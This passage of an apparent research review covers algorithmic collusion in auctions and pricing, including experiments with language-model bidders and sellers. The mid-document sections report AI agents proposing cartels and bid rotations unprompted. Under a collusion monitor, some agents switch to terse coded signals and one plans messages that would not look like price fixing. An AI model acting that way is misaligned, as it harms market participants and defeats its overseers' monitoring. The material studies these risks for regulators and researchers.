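Under a tight budget, such a bidder bids far below its values even if it ignores its rivals. When Rawat raised budgets from a quarter of the expected value of all the items to that full value, revenue rose by 94 per cent of its average in the first version and 72 per cent in the second. An investigator who sees only the bids and the revenue could easily mistake tight budgets for collusion.

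The mistake would matter because the remedies differ. Switching from first-price to second-price rules raises revenue when the bidders are contextual bandits and lowers it when they are pacing a budget. Rawat does not try to explain the reversal, but it may come from how the bidders set their bids. A pacing bidder adjusts its bids to its spending and has no separate reason to shade them for profit. Making it pay its own bid therefore brings in more money, unless it would have spent its whole budget anyway.

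The details fit this. In the first version, the first-price advantage came almost entirely from bidders whose rule never lets them bid above value. These bidders may therefore leave money unspent when they pay only the second-highest bid. In the second version, the advantage was about 1,700 per 1,000 auctions with loose budgets and about 130 with tight ones.

Bidders that care about return on investment can look just as suspicious. Bichler and colleagues derive the equilibrium for two such bidders with uniform values and a reserve price of 0.05: a bidder with value v bids

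v / (1 + ln(v/0.05)).

When both bidders care about return on investment, a bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.21, about half of what a profit-maximising bidder would bid. By the usual benchmark, such a low bid looks like strong evidence of collusion, although each bidder is acting alone. Even if only one of the two cares about return on investment, revenue can be 30 per cent lower in a first-price auction than in a second-price one.

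### When owners choose how much to explore

In all these simulations the researcher sets the exploration rate, but in a real market each owner would choose its own and might tune its algorithm to outbid a passive rival. Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, revised in August 2026, proves that letting owners choose does not completely eliminate the low bids, and the theorem covers first-price auctions. In the model, two owners who care about long-run average profit each pick a constant exploration rate for a Q-learning algorithm without memory. In every equilibrium, both earn more than the competitive profit.

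The proof depends on the case where only one algorithm explores. Suppose that, in the auction with 19 possible bids, B explores in 10 per cent of auctions and A never does. Both end up preferring 0.95, but B sometimes makes a lower bid at random and loses. A then earns 0.05 instead of its usual average of 0.025, so over time A averages 0.0274 and B 0.0226. An owner whose rival explores can therefore always earn more than the competitive profit by switching off its own algorithm's exploration, so it would never accept the competitive profit or less. If neither algorithm explores, some starting Q-values make both bid low permanently, so their average profit is again above the competitive level.

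The theorem guarantees that profits exceed the competitive level, but not by any particular amount. In the example, A gains about half a per cent of what it could gain if both bid 0.05.

To gauge the size of the effect, Conjeaud simulated two competing shops and a prisoner's dilemma, but not an auction. Except in the equilibrium where neither algorithm explores, the owners chose more exploration than was best for them jointly. An algorithm that explores more learns sooner that undercutting is profitable, and earns more while its rival is still cooperating. This shortens the periods of cooperation, and too much exploration prevents them altogether. In the prisoner's dilemma, equilibrium profits moved closer to the competitive level as the number of players grew.

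Other theory points towards competition. Conjeaud cites Dolgopolov, and Xu and Zhao, who study Q-learning algorithms whose random exploration fades towards zero instead of staying constant. They prove that in the prisoner's dilemma and a related class of games, the competitive outcome is the only one that lasts. Simulated Q-learners often behave differently, perhaps because even a million auctions are too few for these long-run results to apply.

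## Language-model bidders with and without a message channel

A Q-learning bidder starts with no information about auctions and can take a million of them to settle on a bid. A language model's training text includes material about auctions, so it can make a plausible bid the first time. Its bids also depend on the wording of its instructions, and if it can exchange messages with its rivals, it can ask them to bid low. How much messaging adds to collusion depends on how the same models bid without it.

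### Bidding alone in a single auction

Shah and colleagues ran sealed first-price auctions with three bidders that all used the same model. Values were uniform between 0 and 49, so the equilibrium bid was two thirds of a bidder's value. Each bidder took part in only one auction, so it had no later profits at stake and no record of its rivals.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, three large models that answer without extended reasoning, missed the equilibrium by 24 to 28 per cent of the average equilibrium bid, about as much as people do. Most of their errors were overbids, which benefit the seller. Excluding bids within 2 per cent of equilibrium, 86 to 98 per cent of their bids were too high, compared with 68 per cent for people.

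Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, missed by 38 per cent, and 82 per cent of its errors were bids too low. It couldn't coordinate with anyone, and there were no future auctions to coordinate for. A seller who saw only the bids could still mistake a group of such bidders for a cartel.

Shah and colleagues found no meaningful learning when they ran several auctions in a row and showed the bidders earlier results. Because a model like GPT-4o overbids without a message channel, experiments on it need the same kind of control group as the experiment with students in Irvine.

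### One clause in the instructions

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested language models in the known-value setting of Banchio and Skrzypacz. They collected the auction data in March 2024 using a 2023 version of GPT-4. Two bidders with the same value v competed in 300 consecutive auctions. After each auction, each bidder was told whether it had won and the lowest bid that would have won. Its next prompt contained the results of the last 100 auctions and two files the model had written for itself, one of plans and one of insights. The bidders could not communicate.

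Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 12 series of auctions for each. Both prompts instructed the model to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies, but they differed in one clause. One prompt included the reminder that "lower bids will lead to lower payments and thus higher profits (when you win)", and the other included the statement that "higher bids will make you more likely to win the auction", both of which are true of any first-price auction.

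With the first prompt, bids were often well below v, and a bidder's average profit was 0.115v per auction. With the second, bids were close to v and the average profit was 0.006v. If the two bidders bid almost nothing and split the wins, each would average 0.5v, while competition would leave them practically nothing. The profit indices are therefore

0.115/0.5 = 0.23 and 0.006/0.5 = 0.01.

The seller collected about 77 per cent of v in the first case and 99 per cent in the second. GPT-4 reached an index of 0.23, far below the 0.79 that Q-learning bidders reached, but it needed only 300 auctions. It still bid low when its instructions favoured low bids, even though it received the feedback on the lowest winning bid that pushed Q-learning bidders up to about 0.90.

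The reason for the low bids is less clear. The bidders may have held back because each expected retaliation, or they may have taken a reminder about low payments too literally. Fish and colleagues report only bids and profits for the auctions. They examined the models' reasoning in a separate experiment, in which two GPT-4 sellers repeatedly set prices for competing products.

Prompt wording also affected prices in the experiments by Fish and colleagues. Prices were above the competitive level under both prompts, but lower when the prompt mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. When asked directly whether a lower price sells more, the model answered yes 20 times out of 20 under either prompt. The clause therefore seems to have worked by drawing attention to information the model already had, and the clauses in the auction prompts may have worked the same way.

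The researchers then tested whether the sellers' notes affected their prices. They rewound finished runs to an early period, replaced a seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the seller choose again. The seller set substantially higher prices than before. This test can't be run on people, because researchers can't replace a person's thought and repeat the same decision. But concern about price wars can be only part of the explanation for the high prices. Price wars came up in only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the sellers' plans, although 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one.

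Telling sellers to be impatient did not help buyers. In theory, a lower discount factor δ makes collusion harder to sustain, so Fish and colleagues told the sellers that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. The average price was 1.685 with this instruction and 1.689 without it, and the sellers' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often with it. Fish and colleagues suggest that any mention of the future, even one that plays it down, may lead the model to consider it more.

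When the two sellers had different prompts, the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting earned more. An owner who copies more successful competitors would therefore move towards the more competitive wording. The auction experiments always gave both bidders the same prompt, so they cannot show whether this happens in auctions.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, using the prompt that had produced the higher prices. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, giving a profit index of 0.43. After two years of progress in models, GPT-5.2 still tended to price above the competitive level. They did not repeat the auctions, so the figure of 0.23 still comes from the old model.

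### Coordinating through bids alone

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a bidding game in which the agents, unlike the GPT-4 bidders, were told to cooperate. The prompt told each agent to bid well below the equilibrium as a signal, to match an opponent that also bid low, and to bid high in the next round to punish one that took advantage. Over runs of ten rounds, the agents lowered their bids together and settled on the outcome with the highest joint payoff. In one run, one agent dropped its bid to 0.1 while the other dropped only to 0.2. The lower bidder then calculated the long-term gain from continuing to signal and did not retaliate. Two agents with the same plan evidently don't need messages to coordinate, but here the researchers supplied the plan in the prompt.

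Tolety's *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* studies language models bidding in repeated Dutch auctions without communication. In a standard Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until a bidder accepts it. Each bidder in effect chooses the price at which it will accept, and pays that price if nobody accepts sooner. In a single auction, this is the same decision as choosing a sealed first-price bid.

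In Tolety's version, the bidders receive money instead of paying it. A platform posts payouts and the bidders decide when to accept, so they gain if they all hold out for more. The models obtained payouts above the competitive level when there were few bidders, but went back to competing when there were more. Some coordinated on an obvious moment to accept, while others followed patient strategies that tracked the incentives in Tolety's theoretical model. Theory predicts that the number of bidders has the same effect in first-price auctions. Tolety argues that changing the market, for instance by adding bidders, can reduce such collusion more than limiting the models' capabilities.

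Dutch and sealed-bid auctions are less alike when they are repeated. Everyone in a Dutch auction sees the price at which it stopped, so a bidder can't accept early without the others noticing. In a sealed-bid auction, whether they notice depends on what the seller publishes.

### Giving sellers a channel

*Shall We Team Up* (2024), an early pricing experiment, compared language-model sellers with and without a message channel. Prices settled at about 7 by round 400 when the sellers could not exchange messages, above the competitive price of 6. Sellers that could exchange messages made explicit price agreements within the first 30 rounds.

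The closest study to a sealed-bid auction with messages is *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, which ran a market where five sellers and five buyers traded metal in lots. A lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. Each round, every agent could name a price for one lot. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices. The agents knew that a session lasted 30 rounds.

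A seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, who received it in the next round. The prompt did not suggest a use for the channel. The researchers expected capable models to take its presence as a hint to collude, so part of the channel's effect may come from that hint rather than from what the sellers wrote. In one early message, a seller urged the others to hold firm on higher prices, saying buyers might move up if nobody undercut too quickly.

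The average trade price was $90.52 in ten sessions with messages and $87.71 in ten without, all using GPT-4.1. This difference is uncertain because the 95 per cent intervals overlap. The changes in the sellers' asking prices and private reasoning were clearer. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the reasoning for signs of coordination on a scale from 1 to 4. Repeated ratings of the same 500 rounds agreed closely, but this does not show that the ratings were accurate.

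Dividing total profit by average profit per lot gives a rough estimate of how many lots the sellers sold out of a possible 150. These estimates, shown in the last column of the table, suggest why the sellers that could talk earned less.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
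| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers that could send messages appear to have held out for prices that the buyers refused. If they had sold every lot at $90, they would have made $1,500. Profits varied a lot between sessions and their intervals overlap, so it is safer to conclude that messages did not raise profits than that they lowered them.

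The choice of model also seemed to matter. In sessions with a mixture of buyers, GPT-4.1 sellers traded at $91.44 on average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers at $88.63. Groups containing both models fell in between, though the intervals again overlap. The Claude sellers lowered their asking prices more readily to get a sale.

### Oversight and pressure

In the oversight condition, the researchers told sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licence of anyone who colluded. Another agent rated the messages for collusion every round. If it ever gave the highest rating, all the sellers received a further warning and could send no more than five characters at a time for the rest of the session.

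At first the sellers discussed prices openly anyway, and soon triggered the restriction. Some then tried to keep coordinating within the five-character limit by sending a downward arrow, a tilde that the researchers read as a call to keep prices steady, or the word "wait". One seller, warned from the start, planned a message that would invite others to share information without looking like price fixing. Overall, though, the measures worked, lowering the average trade price to $86.24, with an interval that does not overlap with that for unsupervised messages. The experiment cannot show how much of this drop came from the warning, the monitoring or the five-character limit, since the sellers faced all three.

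Pressure for profit cancelled the effect of oversight. The researchers added a message from the seller's chief executive saying that management was tracking the seller's average trade price and that a seller without healthy margins would be "decommissioned". Trade prices rose to about $96, with or without oversight.

The high prices may owe as much to the target in the chief executive's message as to collusion. The message rewarded the price per trade rather than total profit, so a seller that obeyed it would ask for a high price whatever its rivals did. In one session, a seller noted in round 10 that unity among the sellers had protected margins, although the lack of trades meant that nobody had made any money. The practical risk for a company deploying such agents is similar either way, because margin targets are common and the people who set them may never think of them as instructions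 about competitors.

### How a cartel forms in chat

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* includes transcripts of models setting up a cartel. Three sellers and three buyers, all language models from around 2025, traded for eight rounds. They submitted sealed bids and asks, and matched pairs traded at the midpoint. Any agent could privately message any other, and the prompt did not hint at coordination. It told the agents that they were only executing trades and that another system handled risk checks, which may have made them less cautious.

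The messages come from many different games, but they follow a recognisable sequence that starts with a proposal, often in the first round. Grok 4, for example, wrote to the other sellers, "Suggest minimum of 25 USD to maximize profits. Agree?"

The bidders next settle what price each will ask. Some groups fixed one price for everybody, while others staggered their asks or took turns. GPT-4o proposed asking 70 while its partner asked 71, so that GPT-4o would win, and then swapping in the next round. OpenAI's o4-mini proposed asking 79 while the others asked 80 or more, after which another bidder would take its turn. Both proposals are forms of bid rotation with cover bids. The models presumably learned the scheme from their training text, so they do not need thousands of auctions to discover it.

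The other sellers then agree. Grok 3 Mini, for example, endorsed another seller's suggestion and repeated the price of 45. When a seller undercuts the others, they complain. Claude Sonnet 4 objected to "S1's aggressive pricing hurting all sellers" and suggested a minimum of 80. Claude Opus 4 wrote in one game that the sellers needed "firmer commitment" to asks of 85 and above, and in another congratulated them on four trades at 70 or more. No seller threatens a specific punishment in these messages. Complaints reduce a defector's profit only if lower prices follow, and the published extracts do not include the bids that would show whether they did.

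OpenAI's o3 used the game logs to score each agent from 0 to 10 for "illegality", the study's term. The highest shares of games with a score of at least 7 were 75 per cent for Grok 4 and 71 per cent for DeepSeek R1. The lowest were 23 per cent for GPT-4o and 19 per cent for Grok 3 without reasoning. The share for o3 itself was 51 per cent.

These percentages are a shaky measure of cartels. A model scored the games, including some of its own, and gave high scores to different kinds of conduct. When the researchers blocked messages between sellers, some sellers made arrangements with buyers. Claude Opus 4 repeatedly agreed with one buyer that it would ask 40, the buyer would bid 64, and they would trade at 52. The scorer gave this 9 out of 10. The two did get around the auction's matching process, but a buyer and a seller are not rivals, and agreeing on a price is bargaining. The transcripts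 are better evidence that models will propose cartels unasked than of how often they succeed in forming one.

### Agreeing to collude and doing it

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents said separately from what they did. The agents worked together on shared tasks, such as transferring hospital patients or dividing up software jobs, rather than bidding in auctions. Two of the agents had a private channel. In the control runs, all the agents used one public channel.

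GPT-5.4 rated the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5. To assess collusion in the agents' actions, Nakamura and colleagues compared the agents' regret, measured in reward instead of profit. If the pair with the private channel had less regret than the rest of the group, it had gained an advantage.

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models. With no instruction to collude, the pair's advantage was higher than in the control runs for 11 models, but the rating of the messages rose by a point or more for only two. They interpret this as hidden collusion, but the evidence is weak because their test counts any increase, however small. If the private channel had no effect and each model was equally likely to score above or below its control, 11 or more of the 19 would show an increase about one time in three.

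The evidence is stronger for pairs instructed to maximise their joint reward. The advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models, which would happen by chance about one time in a hundred, and the message rating also rose by at least a point for 15. But the correlation between the two measures across models was −0.14, so the models whose messages sounded most collusive did not gain more from them. Nakamura and colleagues call the extreme case "collusion on paper", where agents plan in their messages to collude but then often choose non-collusive actions. This may happen because the agents coordinate badly or because the collusive action is not open to them.

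Newer models showed a similar gap in August 2026. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. The models could send email under pseudonyms, and they began coordinating prices once they learned their machines would share a busy street in San Francisco. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, which looks like defection rather than a failure to coordinate.

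Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists markets among the places where it expects AI agents to meet more often, and warns that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. Knudsen (2026), in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»*, reports that an Anthropic experiment with interacting agents led to price cooperation and sabotage.

Messages can mislead anyone who monitors bidders. They can exaggerate what a group of agents achieves, or look harmless while an agent gains an unfair advantage. Reading them is still worthwhile, since collusion fell significantly when Nakamura and colleagues had the private channel audited.

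### What carries over to a sealed first-price auction

There is little direct evidence on language models that exchange messages before sealed first-price bids. The GPT-4 bidders in first-price auctions could not exchange messages, and the sellers who could were trading in double auctions, which have different rules. Some of those sellers' behavior probably carries over, because a model's readiness to propose a price floor or a rotation does not depend much on how the market sets the price. Its response to a warning or to pressure from its owner should not depend much on that either.

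The low profits of the sellers that could talk probably do not carry over to first-price auctions. Those sellers lost sales because buyers could refuse to trade. In a first-price auction without a reserve price, the seller has to accept the highest bid, however low, so if the bidders agree to bid next to nothing, one of them still gets the item. A reserve price gives the seller some of the power to refuse that the buyers had. The double auction also set the price midway between the bid and the ask, so a seller who raised its ask by $1 raised its price by only 50 cents, while the winner of a first-price auction keeps all of any reduction in its bid.

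Other differences make collusion harder in a first-price auction. In one of the chat transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned asks of 65, 66 and 67 to three sellers so that all three would trade in the same round, leaving no loser to compensate. In a first-price auction for a single item, only one bidder can win, so the other colluders have to wait for a later turn.

Messages make it easy for bidders to agree on whose turn it is to win, but a bidder that is due to lose can still gain by breaking the agreement. Whether language models do so will depend on how much weight they give to later auctions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct in the vending simulation suggests that some will.

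None of these auction experiments let the winner pay the losers, either. In the experiment with students in Irvine, allowing such payments hurt the seller far more than messages alone did. That experiment would be easy to repeat with language models.

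## Experiments that force one bidder to defect

Two bidders that both bid 0.05 for an item worth 1 may be colluding, with each ready to punish the other for bidding more, or neither may have learned that a bid of 0.10 earns more. The bids and profits look the same either way. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter can force one bidder to bid 0.10 in one auction and watch what the other does next.

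### Weighing the gain against the later loss

While both bid 0.05 and split the ties, each earns 0.475 per auction. The forced defector wins outright at 0.10 and earns 0.90, a gain of 0.425. If both then bid 0.95 as punishment, each earns 0.025, so every punishing auction costs the defector 0.45. When the punishment lasts k auctions and both then return to 0.05, defection does not pay if

0.45(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ 0.425.

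One auction of punishment is enough to deter defection only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.94. Two are enough if δ is at least 0.59, and endless punishment is enough if δ is at least 0.49, the threshold from the theory of repeated auctions. For software that bids very often, δ is close to 1, so even a very short punishment could be enough. If the rival instead keeps bidding 0.05, nothing is enforcing the low bids, because the defector keeps its extra 0.425 and can gain the same amount again in the next auction.

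To show that the rival is punishing the defection, the experimenter has to compare its response with that of a bidder that cares only about the next auction, since that bidder may also raise its bid. If it expects to face 0.10 again, it would bid 0.15 and earn 0.85. Bidding 0.95 would earn it only 0.05, so a jump that large makes sense only as a response aimed at later auctions.

The result can also depend on how long the forced defection lasts, so an experiment that forces a single defection can miss a longer one that is profitable. Suppose the rival always copies the defector's last bid (tit-for-tat). A defector that bids 0.10 once and returns to 0.05 loses the next auction, which costs it 0.475. With a δ of 0.95, that loss outweighs the gain from defecting. But a defector can exploit this rule by bidding 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 in turn, winning by 0.05 each time, then dropping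 to 0.05 for one auction and starting again. It averages 0.67 per auction, 40 per cent more than it would earn by continuing to bid 0.05.

### Punishment among pricing algorithms

Calvano and colleagues (2020) introduced this test for learning algorithms in a study of pricing, where cutting a price corresponds to raising a bid. Two Q-learning sellers competed repeatedly, and each could base its price on both prices from the previous period. The bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions lacked that memory. In a passage quoted in *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), Calvano and colleagues describe strategies with "a finite phase of punishment followed by a gradual return to cooperation".

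Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. They let each pair learn, switched the learning off, and forced one seller to undercut for one period. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs. Prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006, after about five periods on average. The undercutting seller gained 0.035 at once but lost 0.208 afterwards, and undercutting was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs.

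Studies in other pricing environments report similar responses. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), both sellers kept prices low for several periods after a forced cut, whatever the state of demand, and then returned quickly to high prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a newer type of learning algorithm that can set any price rather than only those on a short list. The runs that reached collusion also had punishments that discouraged deviations.

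### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Rawat, later distinguished genuine from spurious collusion. Collusion is genuine if learned rewards and punishments sustain it, and spurious if the algorithms have explored too little to find a profitable deviation. They classed their own earlier results as genuine because forced price cuts provoked a response and the outcome depended on δ. They classed high prices as spurious when these came from starting the algorithms with inflated profit estimates.

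By that standard, much of the low bidding in first-price simulations looks spurious, since it depended on the high starting estimates. It also depended on δ, even though the bidders had no memory and so couldn't recognise a defection. In auctions, sensitivity to δ is therefore weak evidence of collusion sustained by punishment.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the pricing results are not fully genuine either. They forced a seller to raise its price instead of cutting it, and the rival still cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had already found this pattern. It is odd behaviour for a cartel, but it does not rule out deterrence, since a strategy can punish any departure from the agreed price.

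A stronger objection is that the best possible plan against a rival whose strategy is held fixed earned a seller 17.5 per cent more on average than continuing to collude. At least one seller could have gained in all but one of the 1,024 pairs. The sellers' responses deter a single price cut followed by a return to the old strategy, but not a plan that anticipates those responses, just as copying fails to deter the climbing bidder above. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs until their strategies had settled, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the average gain was still 10.4 per cent.

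Both sides are partly right. The response to a single price cut is real and costly, so it would discourage a seller that occasionally tests a lower price, but it would not stop a firm whose engineers had studied the rival's algorithm and designed a sequence of cuts to exploit it.

### Changing what a language model plans

A language model writes down its reasons, which gives experimenters another way to study whether the prospect of punishment affects its pricing. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in their GPT-4 pricing runs and gave one seller a plan to avoid a price war. They kept the price history unchanged but erased the seller's notes on what it had learned. They collected 3,024 new decisions by trying three such plans in 42 runs, for both sellers and at 12 periods. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5 per cent of the markup a monopolist would charge.

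Erasing the notes could also have affected prices. But when Fish and colleagues erased the notes and inserted plans to undercut the competitor, prices fell by 0.038, so the content of the plan influenced the price. The price-war plans had a larger effect on sellers whose instructions mentioned undercutting (0.058) than on the others (0.020), perhaps because the others were already inclined to avoid price wars.

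This experiment tests how a seller acts when its plan warns of a price war, but not whether its competitor would start one. To study the competitor's response, Fish and colleagues relied on ordinary play, where a seller's price tended to follow its competitor's previous price. A competitor's price cut of 1.00 was associated with a cut of about 0.10 in the next period under one prompt and 0.02 under the other (coefficients of 0.103 and 0.022).

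Competing sellers can produce the same pattern, because a lower rival price often makes a lower price more profitable. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) reports a coefficient of 0.21 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, when the model was told to care only about profit in the current period and so had no reason to punish a rival. The paper also reports that several models wrote about price wars or retaliation but did not retaliate when a rival cut its price.

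### Is anyone enforcing the cartel?

Tran and Yu adapted the forced-defection test to language models, whose answers vary from one run to the next. They copy a running market, including its sellers' histories and notes, and use the same random draws in both copies. In one copy, they force a seller to cut its price for one period. Any later difference between the copies should come from the cut, apart from some remaining randomness in how the models run.

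Tran and Yu measure enforcement as the rival's price cut divided by the defector's. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period, instead of 1.81 as in the untouched copy, the response is 1. A seller that only maximises its current profit would have a response of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment if it is clearly larger than that and the forced cut does not raise the defector's profit. As a check, they tested a model they had told to punish, and its response was 1.72.

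Tran and Yu then trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model, by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat answers that earned more profit. Before training, it charged far more than a monopolist would and ignored its rival. They trained it against a copy of itself, a rival that copied the model's last price, and a rival that charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10 to 25 per cent in about half the periods. After training, they paired each agent with a copy of itself and forced one of the two to cut its price by 10 per cent. The table gives the results for the first training run against each opponent.

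| Opponent in training | Price index | Profit relative to competition | Response to the cut | Defector's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheater | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

(The price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The gain is in units of one period's competitive profit.)

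The agents trained against their own copies learned to add a fixed amount to cost, which put their prices close to the competitive level. Cutting prices from that level loses money even if nobody responds. The agents trained against tit-for-tat learned to keep prices high because that opponent would match any cut. They did not learn to match cuts themselves, so if two copies had played each other, either could have undercut the other without retaliation. All three training runs gave this result.

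The agents trained against the cheater charged almost the same prices and earned almost the same profits, but they matched any price cut in full. They learned to do this because the cheater raised its price again after a cut, whether or not the agent responded. An agent that copied the cut one period late therefore undercut the cheater and profited immediately. Two copies of such an agent enforce high prices on each other, although training never rewarded them for deterring cuts.

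This happened in only four of nine training runs, or seeds, and in two of those the cut was only slightly unprofitable. Even in the runs that count as enforcement, small cuts could still be profitable. In three other runs the copies kept prices high, but a 10 per cent cut was profitable. In the last two, their prices fell to cost or below. The result is good evidence that training can create enforcement by accident, but nine runs are too few to estimate reliably how often it does. The 95 per cent interval for the true share is 14 to 79 per cent.

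None of the nine runs learned to deter the cheater with a price war. Pricing well below the competitive level would have stopped the cheating for ten periods and earned about 5 per cent more than matching the cuts. The agents tried this in only 5 to 23 of about 40,000 responses, too few to learn from. When Tran and Yu substituted the price war for one response in ten during training, all four runs learned it. But after training, only one of the four pairs made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable. The other three used the price war mostly in situations like those where they had learned it.

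Of the nine language models prompted but not trained for the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished defection. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, and one of its written plans was to match cuts immediately without going lower. But a model can be ready to punish without having established a cartel. Only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level.

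Tran and Yu also tested Q-learning agents in a simulated financial market, where trading less aggressively keeps prices favourable for both traders. The agents' trading was 86 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. When one agent was forced to defect, the defection was profitable and the other agent never responded. The agents had stopped placing aggressive orders because random trades had made those orders look unprofitable. The same kind of algorithm did punish defection in the pricing game, so its behaviour in one market does not reliably predict how it will behave in another.

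### What an auction version would need

None of Tran and Yu's agents bid in a first-price auction. To adapt their experiment to one, a researcher would copy the bidders and the auction, keep the values and tie-breaking coin tosses the same in both copies, and force one bidder to outbid the other in one copy. The result would depend heavily on what the seller discloses.

If both bidders bid 0.05 and learn only whether they won, the rival cannot tell a defection from a lost coin toss. Half the time it would have lost the toss anyway, so the forced bid cannot change its behaviour. It might instead react to a run of losses. Five losses in a row happen by chance once in 32 times, so a rival might reasonably wait that long before punishing. By then, ignoring discounting, the defector has gained 2.1, and cancelling that gain would take five punishing auctions. The experiment would have to force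 the defection for long enough to trigger this punishment.

Tran and Yu's trading experiments show that punishment is harder to detect when traders have less information. Traders told to punish responded clearly when they could see each other's orders, with a score of 0.34. When they saw only the total of all orders, the score was 0.06, which was not clearly different from zero, and random trades often set off punishment when nobody had defected. An auction experiment would therefore need control bidders who are told to punish and who work under the same disclosure rule as the other bidders. If the test can't detect punishment by the control bidders, a lack of response from the others is only weak evidence that they don't punish.

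The test is easier if the seller publishes the winning bid, or if the bidders take turns and the experimenter can make one of them win out of turn. Private values make the test harder, because a rival may take a higher bid as a sign that the item is worth more to the bidder who made it in that auction.

The experimenter must also decide whether to leave learning on. A bidder without memory can't respond to a defection when learning is off, because it always makes the same bid. With learning on, repeated losses eventually push it to try another bid. Conjeaud calls this "reactive commitment": the algorithm leaves room for cooperation but turns competitive if its opponent keeps exploiting it. The reaction can be too slow for a test of one or two auctions to detect. With Banchio and Skrzypacz's settings, the estimate for a shared bid of 0.05 is 47.5. If the next-best estimate is 46.5, the bidder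 has to lose 43 auctions in a row before it switches.

These experiments need bidders that the experimenter can copy. Tran and Yu suggest that, for agents already in use, an auditor could build a replica of the market or compare deviations across similar markets, with less precise results.

### Why the answer changes the remedy

If bidders bid low because their profit estimates are out of date, the seller can help them learn by disclosing the lowest bid that would have won. If the bidders are enforcing a cartel, the same information helps them notice defections, and the seller would do better to hide it.

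Pairing trained agents with new partners has similarly mixed effects. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers that had not trained together and switched learning off, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In an earlier version by Calvano and colleagues, learning stayed on, and the profit index fell from 85 to about 20 per cent before partly recovering. But an agent that has learned a general rule can apply it to a new partner. When Tran and Yu paired an agent trained against cheaters with one trained against tit-for-tat, prices stayed at the same high level, and the first agent still matched its partner's price cuts.

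If bidders do punish defection, the seller can make them less likely to meet again. If the chance of meeting again is only one half after each auction, the effective δ is at most 0.5. In the example above, a punishment of one or two auctions then no longer deters defection, and only a much longer one could.

Rawat argues that auction designers need to know which changes prevent revenue shortfalls more than they need to know the cause. That is reasonable for measures such as attracting more bidders, which should help the seller whatever the cause, but less so for disclosure, where a wrong diagnosis could lead a seller to strengthen the cartel it was trying to break.

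## Statistical screens on bid records

An investigator looking at real tenders has only the bids that firms have already made and cannot force a firm to defect. The investigator therefore has to use a screen, a statistical test that flags patterns unlikely under independent bidding. *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2021) lists Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries whose authorities have adopted automated screens. Imhof and colleagues note that many cartel cases still begin with a confession or a whistleblower. Screens can then show how far the cartel reached, since an insider may know about only some of the rigged contracts.

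Nearly all the evidence on screens comes from human-run firms bidding for public works, where the lowest bid wins.

### Five contracts, three firms

Suppose three firms bid for five similar contracts, and the buyer will pay at most 100 for each.

| Contract | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Winner | Gap from winner to next bid | Gap between losing bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 96 | 97 | A | 6 | 1 |
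| 2 | 95 | 89 | 97 | B | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 98 | 96 | 91 | C | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 90 | 97 | 96 | A | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 96 | 92 | 97 | B | 4 | 1 |

The winners follow a strict rotation. If the firms were equally strong and bid independently, all 243 possible sequences of winners would be equally likely. Six of these are strict rotations, so a strict rotation would occur by chance 2.5 per cent of the time. A sequence in which the winner merely changed every time would be much weaker evidence of collusion, because it would occur by chance 20 per cent of the time.

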